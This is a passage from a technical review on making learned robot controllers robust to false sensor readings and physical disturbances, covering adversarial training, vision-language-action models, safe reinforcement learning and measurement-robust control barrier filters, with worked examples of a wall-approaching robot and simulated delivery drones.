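Simply attacking the controller during reinforcement learning worked badly. A simulated humanoid earned a reward of 5,271 after standard training, but only 234 when it had been under attack for half of the training steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore took another route. They proved a limit on the reward that the strongest adversary can take away, and this limit is proportional to the largest change in the controller's behaviour that any permitted false state can cause. So they added a penalty on that change to the training objective. For a controller that always gives the same action in the same state, the penalty is proportional to

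$$\sum_{s} \; \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \lVert \pi(s) - \pi(\hat s) \rVert$$

With this penalty, the humanoid earned a reward of 6,624 undisturbed and 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks, compared with 884 for the standard controller under that attack. The penalty helped a one-legged hopping robot less. Its reward still fell from 3,523 to 1,403 under attack, though the standard controller's fell to 733. The penalty did not reduce either robot's reward when undisturbed.

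An attack that only maximizes the change in the controller's next action may miss slower ways to cause failure. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) addresses this by alternating between training the controller and training an adversary that learns which false states reduce the controller's total reward.

A push differs from a false reading because it changes the true state. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots against an adversary that applies forces at chosen points, such as the foot of a hopping robot. Both players observe the true state. The controller picks an action $a_t$, the adversary picks a force $b_t$, and they compete over the same reward:

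$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t, b_t)\Big]$$

The controller trains for several rounds against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against the fixed controller, and the cycle repeats. Pinto and colleagues had the adversary apply forces because many modelling errors act like forces. For example, unexpectedly high friction resembles a push against the direction of motion. Their controllers coped better than standard ones when the robot's mass or the ground's friction differed from training. Under normal conditions, the best controllers earned 7% to 8% more reward than standard ones on two of the five tasks, about 1% less on two others, and the same on the easiest.

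An adversary can be too strong or too weak to train against well. Pinto and colleagues warn that an extremely strong adversary can always prevent the controller from doing its task, so the controller learns nothing. *Keep on Going* (2025) describes how, with humanoid robots, an adversary rewarded only for the controller's loss may stop improving, and the controller then adapts to its weak attacks. The paper's remedy is to reward the adversary separately for causing safety failures. Newer work such as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still builds on the original game.

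The two kinds of training teach the wall robot's controller different responses. Suppose the robot is 0.5 m from the wall. If an adversary makes the sensor report 0.55 m, the controller cannot detect the error and can only be cautious in advance. If the adversary instead shoves the robot to 0.45 m, the sensor reports the new distance correctly and the controller can slow down.

### Average conditions and worst conditions

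Domain randomisation trains a controller without an adversary. At the start of each simulated run, the simulator draws the friction, masses, sensor noise or colours at random from ranges that engineers chose. Developers can combine this randomisation with a safety filter during training, as in CBF-RL. Image augmentation applies the same idea to recorded demonstrations. The training program changes an image's brightness or hue, or shifts the image slightly, and keeps the demonstrator's action as the correct answer.

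Let $J(\pi,\omega)$ be the controller's expected reward in conditions $\omega$, and $\Omega$ the range of conditions. Randomisation and adversarial training then have different objectives:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}\big[J(\pi,\omega)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi \; \min_{\omega\in\Omega} J(\pi,\omega)$$

If engineers randomise the wall robot's sensor offset evenly between −5 and +5 cm, a controller that stops at a reading of 0.33 m gets too close in the 20% of runs where the sensor reads more than 3 cm too long. This controller may still have the highest average reward if the reward for getting near the wall is large enough. Worst-case training would make it stop at 0.35 m. Pinto and colleagues add that an average assumes a known distribution of conditions, and that many controllers trained for the average are likely to fail in a different environment.

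Random draws also seldom hit a rare combination of conditions, whereas an adversary searches for one. If a failure requires ten independent conditions to all fall in the worst tenth of their ranges, random draws will produce it in one run in ten billion.

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on the VLA π0 in simulated table-top tasks, with 17 kinds of disturbance to its camera images, instructions, actions and surroundings. Extra training with randomly chosen input disturbances did not raise the average success rate, which was 61.8% against 62.6% for the original model. Success with dead pixels rose from 20.8% to 54.5%, but success with ambiguous or distracting instructions fell from 79.2% to 56.7%. Guo and colleagues suspect that the network had adapted to a few easy disturbances.

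Random variation during training can be enough when the disturbance has few parameters. The spotlight attack by Watanabe and colleagues has six, and a small VLA trained with random colour and sharpness changes withstood even the optimised version in simulation. But the training had also taught the network to ignore colour. When a real arm had to pick a red or a blue ball on request, this VLA succeeded in at most 48.8% of trials, which is about chance, against 78.8% for the VLA without the extra training. When Watanabe and colleagues left hue unchanged and varied only saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, success rose to 95.0%. Developers therefore have to know which features the task needs, because augmentation teaches a network to ignore whatever varies.

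### Two early studies with real sensors

Apart from the deliberate disturbances, the simulated robots of Zhang and Pinto received exact joint positions and speeds. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) tried adversarial training on a real four-wheeled robot with a camera and a lidar, and the results were much worse.

They first generalised the method. In safety-domain training, engineers specify whole regions $D_j$ of possible inputs, each with a permitted output $z_j$. One region might contain every lidar scan that shows an object less than 20 cm ahead, for which the robot must not drive forward. The training objective adds the worst loss in each region to the ordinary loss:

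$$\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\, \max_{x\in D_j} L\big(f_\theta(x), z_j\big)\right]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the regions. If each region is a small neighbourhood around one training example and the ordinary loss is left out, this becomes adversarial training. For the lidar, Lechner and colleagues bounded the worst loss with interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. The resulting ranges may be wider than necessary, but they include every possible output. A low enough bound certifies that the network will not output "forward" for any scan in the region.

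Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error that such training can cause:

- A transient error is a wrong output for one isolated input, while the outputs for all nearby inputs are right.
- A systematic error affects every input, as when a robot always steers slightly to the left.
- A conditional error is confined to one part of the input space, where the average error is high, while it stays low elsewhere.

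They prove that the expected loss is at least as large outside the safety regions as inside them, and argue that the added errors should collect near the regions' borders. The proof assumes that the network cannot fit all its training data well, so it does not cover every network.

In the experiment, an operator switched the robot on and off with gestures. While on, the robot had to keep facing the operator from about a metre away. One network classified the gestures in camera images, and another turned each lidar scan of 541 distances into one of seven movement commands. The lidar network had three levels of safety training. At level 1, the rule against driving forward applied when three neighbouring beams measured less than 20 cm. At level 2, a single beam was enough, and level 3 also covered scans with more open space around the obstacle. Lechner and colleagues ran the robot through seven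 scenarios, such as driving through a gate or out of a corner.

| Training of the lidar network | Accuracy on validation scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

At levels 1 and 2 the robot failed only while driving forward, close to the borders of the safety regions. These were conditional errors, as the theory had predicted. The gesture network had ordinary adversarial training, which changed each colour channel by up to one or two steps out of 255. With standard training and with a limit of one step, it misread two gestures across the seven scenarios. With a limit of two steps, a change people cannot see, it misread 18. These mistakes occurred in every scenario, so Lechner and colleagues classed them as transient.

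The standard lidar network drove best, but Lechner and colleagues constructed a scan with a large object 10 cm ahead for which it output "forward". The safety-trained networks provably avoid this error, but they drove worse. A runtime filter could enforce the same rule by checking the lidar scan and blocking the forward command, so the network could keep its standard training. The study is small, with one robot and seven scenarios, but in it training was a poor way to enforce such a simple rule.

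In a 2022 study, Lechner and colleagues tested 456 models on three tasks to find out whether newer techniques had solved the problem. The techniques included larger networks, vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) and adversarial weight perturbation, which also disturbs the weights during training.

The first task was steering a simulated car from camera images. Most networks with standard training completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions without a crash. None of the networks trained against large disturbances could drive safely. Adversarial training made the driving worse in autumn and at night, conditions the training data did not include.

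In gesture recognition, standard training gave a common type of network 93.5% accuracy on normal images but 2.3% under attack. Adversarial training gave it 68.6% on normal images and 77.0% under attack. The last task repeated the lidar experiment. Larger networks gained a few percentage points, but none with safety training reached the 80% accuracy that the robot needed.

Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of normal accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. That conclusion fits the gains from the newer techniques, which are often only a few points, better than it fits adversarial training as a whole. In the gesture example, accuracy under attack rose by 75 points while normal accuracy fell by 25. If all mistakes count equally, that trade reduces total mistakes only when more than about a quarter of the images carry an attack, and few robots operate in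 such conditions.

One result from 2022 already suggested a smaller loss of performance on normal gestures, about five points. The largest vision transformer, trained with weight perturbation, reached 88.9% on normal gestures and 89.7% under attack, while the best network with standard training reached 94.1% on normal gestures.

### Has the cost shrunk?

For recent VLAs, robustness training can reduce normal performance very little. Guo and colleagues improved π0 in two ways. For each demonstrated action, they searched for the small error that the network handled worst and trained against it. They also trained the network to give the same action when its inputs were disturbed. At each step, a selection rule favoured the kind of disturbance that currently increased the loss most, but still tried the others occasionally. They kept the ordinary loss in the objective throughout.

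Robustness training raised the controller's average success under 17 disturbances from 62.6% to 76.6%, while success without disturbances fell from 96.0% to 95.5%. On a real arm picking up a bowl, both the original and the robustness-trained versions always succeeded in normal conditions after training on 100 demonstrations. With disturbances, the robustness-trained version succeeded in 95.0% of trials and the original in 65.0%.

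Guo and colleagues limited the pixel disturbances to 8/255, the largest limit in the 2022 gesture experiment, where it had cut one network's normal accuracy from 93.5% to 51.8%. The comparison is loose because the tasks and training methods differ, and because the gesture network was trained on about 2,000 images while π0 was trained on thousands of hours of robot data. Varied data seems to help by itself. Fei and colleagues found that VLAs trained on more diverse data were consistently more robust to several kinds of disturbance. *PerturBot* (2026) reports a similar pattern for additional training of π0.5, with success rates of 42% after ordinary fine-tuning, 52% to 56% with one kind of perturbation, and 64% to 68% with two. The margins of error are about 13 points, so the overall rise is more reliable than the ranking of the combinations.

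Controllers still struggle with disturbed actions. π0's success rate fell to 52.4% when noise of 2.5% of the largest possible value was added to its actions, and it failed completely at 5%. Guo and colleagues' training raised success under one common type of action noise only from 31.4% to 36.0%, which they attribute to the limits of a fixed set of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning lets the controller practise recovering from its own wrong movements. *RobustVLA* (2025), a different method with the same name, uses reinforcement learning to continue a VLA's training with noise on its images and actions, and reports better resistance to disturbed actions.

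The earlier conclusion that adversarial training does more harm than good therefore no longer holds in general. But neither Guo and colleagues nor Watanabe and colleagues provide a certificate like the one that ruled out the 2021 lidar networks' worst mistake. An overall success rate can also hide harm from the training, as it did for the VLA that ignored colour.

### Controllers trained to respect a safety limit

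Some reinforcement learning methods treat safety separately from the task. The controller receives a reward for progress and a cost for each violation, and training maximises the reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit $\kappa$. Such a controller can be almost perfectly safe in simulation and still fail when its observations are slightly wrong.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, explain why. In many tasks, breaking the safety rule earns more reward, for example by driving too fast, so training pushes the controller towards the limit of what the rule allows. Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best controller's expected cost is exactly $\kappa$, which leaves no margin. A wall robot trained this way would stop at a reading of 0.3 m, so if the sensor read 5 cm too long,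 the robot would end up 0.25 m from the wall.

One experiment used a simulated car that earns reward for speed but must stay under a speed limit and between two boundaries. Without disturbances, its average cost per run was 0.16. An attack that chose false observations, within a small limit, to cause as many violations as possible raised the cost to 184. A second attack chose the false observations that would earn the car the most reward. It was just as harmful, but it raised the reward from 561 to 625, so an operator who monitored only task performance would have thought the car was doing better than usual.

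Attacks designed to confuse the controller as much as possible can miss this weakness. They often reduced the reward without raising the cost much, probably because a robot under such an attack makes little progress and stays away from danger. A robustness test that measures only task success could therefore pass an unsafe controller.

Training with random noise did not help the car, whose cost under attack was still 184. A version of the penalty by Zhang and colleagues reduced it to between 12 and 14. Adversarial training against the most harmful false observations brought it almost to zero, but the normal reward fell by 10%, from 561 to 506. In a second task, where the car had to circle inside a narrow safe region, the normal reward fell by 40%. Part of this loss is unavoidable because the controller now keeps a margin it previously lacked.

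*Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) studies disturbed actions instead of disturbed observations. Its method, AdvEx-RL, first trains an adversary to break the safety rules as often as possible. It then trains a separate safety controller to behave as differently from the adversary as possible, while preferring states that are less useful to the adversary. At runtime, AdvEx-RL works as a learned filter with a fallback controller. If the adversary's estimate of future violations for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the safety controller takes over.

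Rahman and colleagues compared AdvEx-RL with seven other methods in simulated navigation tasks. All seven were safe when nothing disturbed their actions, but most became much less safe as attacks grew more frequent. AdvEx-RL stayed above 75% on a measure of how long the robot remained safe in each run, which is a clear improvement but far from a guarantee. The experiments did not alter the robot's observations, so they do not show what happens when the monitor receives a false state.

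### Outside the trained range

Robustness training guarantees nothing about disturbances it did not cover. The cars in the 2022 study performed worse in autumn and at night, even though they had been trained against the most harmful pixel changes within the limit. Guo and colleagues found that training helped a little against external forces, which it had not included, but success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. Even the certified lidar networks are guaranteed only for the scans in their safety regions. At level 1, the guarantee does not cover an obstacle thin enough to shorten just two beams.

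Most adversarial training gives no guarantee inside the range either, because the search may have missed the worst disturbance. A certificate for the network covers only its outputs and does not account for braking distance.

The wall robot trained for errors of up to 5 cm stops when its sensor reads 0.35 m. If the sensor slips in its mount and reads 10 cm too long, the robot stops 0.25 m from the wall.

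## Sensor error: correcting the action or correcting the observation

Training for errors of up to 5 cm did not protect the wall robot from a sensor that read 10 cm too long. An ordinary runtime filter would not have protected it either, because the filter calculates its speed limit from the same reading. Engineers can allow for the error either in the check on the action or in the observation the controller receives.

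### How a wrong reading voids the certificate

Suppose the sensor reads 0.2 m too long, so $\hat d = d + 0.2$. The barrier filter limits the speed to $\alpha(\hat d - 0.3)$, which in terms of the true distance is

$$v \;\le\; \alpha\,(\hat d - 0.3) \;=\; \alpha\,(d - 0.1)$$

The filter now keeps the robot at least 0.1 m from the wall instead of 0.3 m. With $\alpha = 1$ per second and a controller that always proposes 1.0 m/s, a robot that starts 1.0 m from the wall crosses the 0.3 m limit after about 1.5 seconds, still moving at 0.2 m/s. It then settles at 0.1 m. The calculated barrier value, $\hat d - 0.3$, stays positive the whole time, so the filter would log no violation.

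Cosner, Singletary and colleagues simulated almost the same situation in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021). A Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot, drove toward a line it must not cross, and its position estimate was always 0.4 m behind its true position. It left the safe set after three seconds with an ordinary filter, but stayed inside with a filter that allowed for the error.

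### Checking the worst state

An error bound $\varepsilon$ narrows the wall robot's true distance to the range between $\hat d - \varepsilon$ and $\hat d + \varepsilon$. To be safe, the speed has to satisfy the barrier condition at every distance in that range. The shortest distance gives the lowest speed limit, so the filter only has to check that one:

$$v \;\le\; \alpha\,(\hat d - \varepsilon - 0.3)$$

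With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ m, the limit is $\alpha(\hat d - 0.5)$. If the sensor reads 0.2 m too long, the limit equals $\alpha(d - 0.3)$, and the robot stops at 0.3 m as intended.

When the sensor is better than assumed, the margin makes the robot stop farther away than necessary. With a perfect sensor, the robot now stops at 0.5 m. If the sensor reads 0.2 m too short, it stops at 0.7 m. A single reading doesn't show which case applies, so the filter has to apply the same margin in all of them.

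### Measurement-robust barrier functions

For most robots the worst state is harder to find, because it depends on the action. If a pillar may be slightly to the left or slightly to the right of where the camera places it, the worst position for a left turn is not the worst for a right turn. Let $X(o)$ be all the states that are possible given the observation $o$. With $a$ and $b$ from the ordinary barrier condition, the action $u$ must satisfy

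$$\min_{x \in X(o)} \; \big[\, a(x)^\top u + b(x) \,\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

This is difficult to check many times a second. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore replaced it with a stricter condition that needs only the estimated state $\hat x$:

$$a(\hat x)^\top u + b(\hat x) \;-\; \varepsilon\,\big(L_b + L_a \lVert u \rVert\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

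$L_a$ and $L_b$ limit how much $a$ and $b$ can change per unit change in the state. If there is always an action that satisfies the condition, $h$ is a measurement-robust barrier function. Dean and colleagues prove that a sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the robot in the original safe set, as long as the error never exceeds $\varepsilon$.

For the wall robot, $a$ is always $-1$, so $L_a = 0$, and $b = \alpha(\hat d - 0.3)$ changes at the rate $\alpha$. The condition then reduces to the speed limit above. When $L_a$ is positive, the margin grows with the size of the action, because a large action in a slightly wrong direction does more harm than a small one. This extra term turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which a computer can still solve while the robot moves.

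The condition also shows how much error a given barrier can tolerate. A safe action is certain to exist if, in every state of the safe set,

$$\varepsilon \;<\; \max\left\{ \frac{\lVert a(x)\rVert}{2L_a},\; \frac{b(x)}{2L_b} \right\}$$

The tolerance is large where the action has a strong effect on $h$, or where $b$ is large, as when the wall robot is far from the wall. Dean and colleagues use this tolerance to plan the training of the network that estimates the state. In their simplified error model, the estimation error at a state is at most $Lr + \sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples within a distance $r$ of that state, and $L$ and $\sigma$ are constants. Quadrupling $n$ halves the second term. Engineers should therefore collect the most data where the tolerance is smallest, instead of spreading it evenly.

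Their test used a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. A program trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated the Segway's position and tilt. The ordinary filter let the robot leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, did not. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, but the robot still stayed safe. This is plausible because $L_a$ and $L_b$ describe the fastest possible change, which the robot rarely encounters. Cosner and colleagues later ran the method on a real Segway with a stereo camera, the first such test on hardware.

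### When the error is too large

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, criticise measurement-robust barriers on two grounds. One may not exist even where an ordinary barrier does, and if the error exceeds the bound, the method guarantees nothing. Their alternative subtracts a term that does not depend on the error bound at all:

$$a(\hat x)^\top u + b(\hat x) \;\ge\; c_1 \lVert a(\hat x) \rVert + c_2 \lVert a(\hat x) \rVert^2$$

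Engineers choose the positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. For the wall robot with $\alpha = 1$, choosing $c_1 + c_2 = 0.2$ again gives the limit $\hat d - 0.5$, but this proof also covers larger errors. The robot stays in the original safe set when errors are small, and in a somewhat larger set when they are larger, up to a limit. If the wall robot's sensor reads 0.25 m too long, the robot stops at 0.25 m instead of 0.3 m. Engineers still need an error bound to know which case applies. If the motors have no limits, this kind of barrier exists wherever an ordinary one does.

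Large constants have drawbacks here too. In a simulated corridor, a robot was supposed to follow a winding path that ran partly outside the walls. With $c_1 = c_2 = 2$ and an actual error of only 0.1, it stayed near the middle of the corridor and hardly followed the path. Very large constants can even reduce robustness, because they make the filter's corrections change sharply with small changes in the reading.

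Sometimes no margin is enough. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) gives the example of a system with one coordinate $x$ that must stay between $-1$ and $1$ but drifts away from zero, with $\dot x = x + u$. Staying inside requires $u \le -1$ at $x = 1$ and $u \ge 1$ at $x = -1$. If the estimate is 0 and the error may be as large as 1, both positions are possible, and no action is safe in both. The wall robot does not have this problem because backing away is safe at every distance.

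A filter that checks only the current state can steer a system into such a trap. In another of their simulations, the filter used a safe action whenever one existed, yet from several starting points the system reached states where none did. Nanayakkara and colleagues therefore add a second barrier, which keeps the system where a safe action for the first barrier is certain to exist. If the second barrier could have the same problem, they add a third, and so on. The construction works only for certain systems and assumes a single action variable with no limit on its size.

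### Where the error bound comes from

Any certificate that uses $\varepsilon$ is only as reliable as the value chosen for it. Random scatter alone is a poor guide to that value, as the example of the cheap range sensor showed.

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, obtain the bound from test runs by conformal prediction, a statistical method that does not need a model of the error. Engineers make $M$ runs in which they know the true state, for example from an external tracking system, and record the largest error in each run. They sort these values and take number

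$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-p) \rceil$$

as the bound, where $p$ is the accepted probability of exceeding it. With 99 runs and $p$ = 5%, this is the 95th smallest value. In a new run, the error stays within the bound at every sampling time with a probability of at least 95%. The bound then grows between samples, because the estimate can drift until the next measurement arrives. The filter evaluates safety at the worst state within the bound, which for obstacle avoidance amounts to making each obstacle larger.

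The guarantee holds for the true state, but only with the chosen probability and for a run of fixed length. A 5% chance of exceeding the bound would be high for a robot that makes many runs a day, and reducing it to 0.1% takes at least 999 calibration runs. The new run must also take place under the same conditions as the calibration runs, so the bound no longer applies if the sensor later slips in its mount.

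In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) let the error bound change during use. Their filter calculates the bound by multiplying a measure of the perception network's uncertainty by a fixed factor, which is the largest ratio of true error to uncertainty in calibration data with outliers removed. They tested it on a simulated small car that detects an obstacle by lidar. The network was trained only on round obstacles with a radius of at most 0.5 m, while the tests used squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m, with 1,000 runs per filter.

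| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Changing bound, uncertainty from one network | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Changing bound, uncertainty from disagreement among several networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Both versions prevented every collision, but the more cautious one left the car stuck in two thirds of the runs. The less cautious version's margin contained the true distance only 20.6% of the time, so it avoided collisions in the experiments but has no formal guarantee of doing so. Both versions also depend on the network being uncertain when it is wrong, and a constant offset in the sensor might cause errors without changing that uncertainty.

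Gao and colleagues warn that a failed state estimate can disable the controller and its safeguards together. They recommend monitoring the age of sensor data and the uncertainty of the estimate during use, and planning a response to each alarm. A delay in sensor data acts like a sensor error because the robot keeps moving after each measurement.

### One worst-case estimate, two uses

The methods described so far use the worst-case state to restrict the action. A filter could instead give the controller that state as its observation and let it choose the action. Zongo and Wei compared these two designs, action filtering and observation filtering, in their simulated drone traffic.

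In each run, about 65 delivery drones flew along crossing and merging routes about 10 km long. Every drone broadcasts the position it calculates from satellite signals, so poor reception corrupts the position used by both the drone and its neighbours. Once a second, the controller can raise or lower a drone's speed by 2.57 m/s or leave it unchanged. A near-collision occurs when two drones come within 100 m of each other. The controller had trained only with accurate positions, so any improvement had to come from the filter.

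Zongo and Wei model the degraded signal as a mixture of the true state $s$ and a false state $\xi$:

$$o = (1-R)\,s + R\,\xi, \qquad |\xi - s| \le \kappa$$

An adversary chooses $\xi$ to hide danger by altering the drones' observed positions and speeds. The limit $\kappa$ is 60 m for each position coordinate and 2 m/s for speed. $R$ sets the severity, from 0 for accurate positioning to 1 for the worst case. At $R = 0.5$, each position coordinate can be wrong by up to 30 m. Headings stay correct because they come from other sensors.

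It follows that the true state differs from the observation by at most $R\kappa$. The filter has no access to $R$, so engineers choose an assumed maximum $R_{\max}$ and use $R_{\max}\kappa$ as the error bound. Both designs then search within that bound for the state with the lowest value of a barrier function:

$$h = \lVert r \rVert^2 - (100\ \text{m})^2 + \beta\, r^\top v_{\text{rel}}$$

Here $r$ is the position of one drone relative to another and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is their relative velocity. The last term is negative when the drones approach each other, and $\beta$, measured in seconds, sets its weight. The answer is a simple formula that moves the two drones towards each other by $R_{\max}\kappa$ along each axis and changes their speeds so that they approach as fast as the bound allows. With $R_{\max} = 0.7$, each drone moves by 42 m per axis.

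The designs differ from here. The action filter predicts $h$ one second ahead for each of the three possible actions and accepts those that preserve at least 80% of the value of $h$. It then picks the accepted action closest to the controller's choice. The observation filter gives the controller the worst-case state instead of the received one, and the drone carries out whatever action the controller selects.

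Action filtering made no measurable difference at any assumed maximum degradation $R_{\max}$. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and little actual degradation, the filter changed almost every action, but the number of near-collisions did not decrease. At least one acceptable action almost always existed, so a shortage of them was not the cause.

Observation filtering worked much better. These are the near-collisions per run with $R_{\max} = 0.7$ and $\beta = 5$ s, averaged over 100 runs:

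| Degradation $R$ | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Mean over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average smallest distance between drones rose from 250 m to 375 m. The filter helped even at $R = 1$, where the actual error could reach 60 m per coordinate, above the filter's assumed maximum of 42 m.

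But when positioning was sound, near-collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per run. That is about two versus eight in 100 runs, so chance could explain much of the difference. The decrease at $R = 1$, from about 67 to eight, is far more certain. False alarms may still cause real harm, which is plausible because near-collisions at $R = 0$ also exceeded the unfiltered rate with $R_{\max} = 1$. A drone that slows down for a nonexistent danger can get in the way of the drone behind it.

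The choice of $R_{\max}$ therefore matters. With $R_{\max} = 0.1$, the filter assumed too little error, and near-collisions stayed close to the unfiltered rate at $R = 0.25$ and above. Zongo and Wei suggest 0.7 to 1.0 among tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs. They chose these values from simulations in which they controlled the degradation, so an operator would first have to measure how bad reception gets along the actual routes.

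### Why did correcting the observation work better?

Zongo and Wei attribute the result to the different time horizons of the two designs. The barrier condition covers a single second, but the controller has learned manoeuvres that take many seconds, such as slowing down early so that another drone can clear a crossing first. If the action filter changes one command partway through, it can spoil the rest of the manoeuvre. Observation filtering leaves the manoeuvre intact and makes the controller begin it sooner.

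The effect of $\beta$ fits this explanation. Zongo and Wei varied it between 1 and 20 seconds, with $R_{\max} = 0.7$. A larger $\beta$ makes the barrier react earlier to fast-approaching drones, including those the controller would have avoided anyway. With action filtering, the near-collision rate was moderate at 1 second, close to the unfiltered rate at 10 seconds and above it at 20. With observation filtering, $\beta$ hardly mattered, because most of the correction comes from moving the positions. This evidence is indirect, though, because they did not test an action filter that plans several steps ahead.

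They name three features of their set-up that put action filtering at a disadvantage:

- They designed the barrier by hand, using only the current distance and closing speed.
- They added the filter to a controller that had trained without it.
- The drone had only three actions, so the filter could make only coarse corrections.

A robot arm with continuous joint speeds lacks the last of these, because a filter can slow it by a few per cent. The result is therefore good evidence against adding a one-step barrier to the kind of controller tested, but much weaker evidence against action filters in general. An adversary who could also falsify headings might defeat observation filtering by making a head-on approach look like a crossing, and Zongo and Wei did not measure how much flight time the extra caution adds.

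Observation filtering also has no certificate of its own. Suppose the wall robot's controller receives $\hat d - 0.2$ instead of $\hat d$. The robot is safe if the controller reliably stops at a reading of 0.3 m, but the filter doesn't ensure this, and a controller that sometimes fails to stop for the wall would still sometimes fail with the corrected reading.

Zongo and Wei note that action filtering can offer a guarantee independent of the controller, which a regulator may require. Their own version would need further assumptions to apply to a pair of drones. For example, its prediction leaves out the other drone's next change of speed, and $h$ can be positive for two drones less than 100 m apart if they are separating quickly enough.

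### A controller trained on false positions

The drones could also have learned to cope with bad positions during training. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, trained a controller adversarially for the same task. At each step, the true observation is replaced with probability $R$ by a false one:

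$$\tilde s = s - \kappa \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla V(s)\big)$$

$V$ is a network that estimates future reward from a state, and $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication. This is the fast gradient sign method again, but it lowers the expected reward instead of raising the imitation error. The limits $\kappa$ are the same as in the filtering study, with 5 degrees added for heading.

Zongo and colleagues first trained a controller on accurate observations and froze it, along with its network $V$. They then trained a second controller on partly false observations, with an invariance penalty for acting differently on the true and the false observation and an anchoring penalty for departing from the frozen controller on true observations. Both penalties were necessary. Without anchoring, near-collisions were frequent even when all positions were accurate, and without the invariance penalty,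 performance fell sharply once more than about half of the observations were false.

The standard controller had almost no near-collisions until about 25% of observations were false. For the adversarially trained controller, that threshold was about 35%. When 95% of observations were false, the standard controller had about 18 near-collisions per run and the trained one had about five. The trained controller also kept the drones farther apart at every level of false observations. With accurate positions, the two controllers were similarly safe, so in this case the added robustness did not reduce safety under normal conditions.

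These counts are not comparable with those of the filtering study, where $R = 0.5$ means that every observation can be wrong by half the full amount. Here, it means that about half of the observations are wrong by the full amount and the rest are exact.

Zongo and colleagues also prove a limit on the reward that false observations can cost the controller:

$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\; Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$$

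$B$ measures how differently the controller acts on true and false observations, $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the expected future reward, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the weight on reward shrinks each second. The paper uses $\gamma = 0.99$, so the fraction equals $99R$, and the limit is too loose to be informative unless $B$ is tiny. The limit also applies to reward, which is only a proxy for near-collisions.

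The study's main weakness is that each observation is true or false independently of the last. A real spoofing attacker can match the genuine signal and then slowly shift the reported position, so that the motion always looks plausible. Zongo and colleagues expect their controller's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. They compared it only with the standard controller, so simple training with random noise might have done as well.

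Zongo and Wei conjecture that this training and observation filtering complement each other. Training would improve the controller's response to danger, and the filter would make sure danger appears in the observation even when the signal is poor. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of the combination.

The two may not combine well. The false observations in training are those with the lowest $V$, so they probably make other drones look too close. If so, the invariance penalty teaches the controller to act the same whether or not a drone looks closer. Observation filtering helps only if the controller acts differently when a drone looks closer, so the training may weaken the response that filtering relies on. The opposite problem is also possible, because the trained controller already keeps wider distances and a corrected observation could widen them further.

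### When safety margins add up

In the wall robot example, the sensor error is at most 0.2 m. Robustness training could teach the controller to allow for that error by proposing a speed of $\alpha(\hat d - 0.5)$, which stops the robot at a reading of 0.5 m.

If we add an action filter that allows for the same error, its speed limit is also $\alpha(\hat d - 0.5)$. The robot moves at the lower of the proposed speed and the limit. These are equal, so it still stops at 0.5 m. In general, if the controller keeps a margin $m_c$ and the filter a margin $m_f$, the robot stops at a reading of

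$$0.3 + \max(m_c,\, m_f)$$

An observation filter works differently. It subtracts 0.2 m from the reading, and the controller then subtracts another 0.2 m from the result. The proposed speed becomes $\alpha(\hat d - 0.7)$, and the robot stops at a reading of

$$0.3 + m_c + m_f = 0.7\ \text{m}$$

| Arrangement | Stops at, sensor exact | Stops at, sensor 0.2 m too long |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.3 m | 0.1 m |
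| Margin in the controller only | 0.5 m | 0.3 m |
| Margin in either filter only | 0.5 m | 0.3 m |
| Margin in the controller and an action filter | 0.5 m | 0.3 m |
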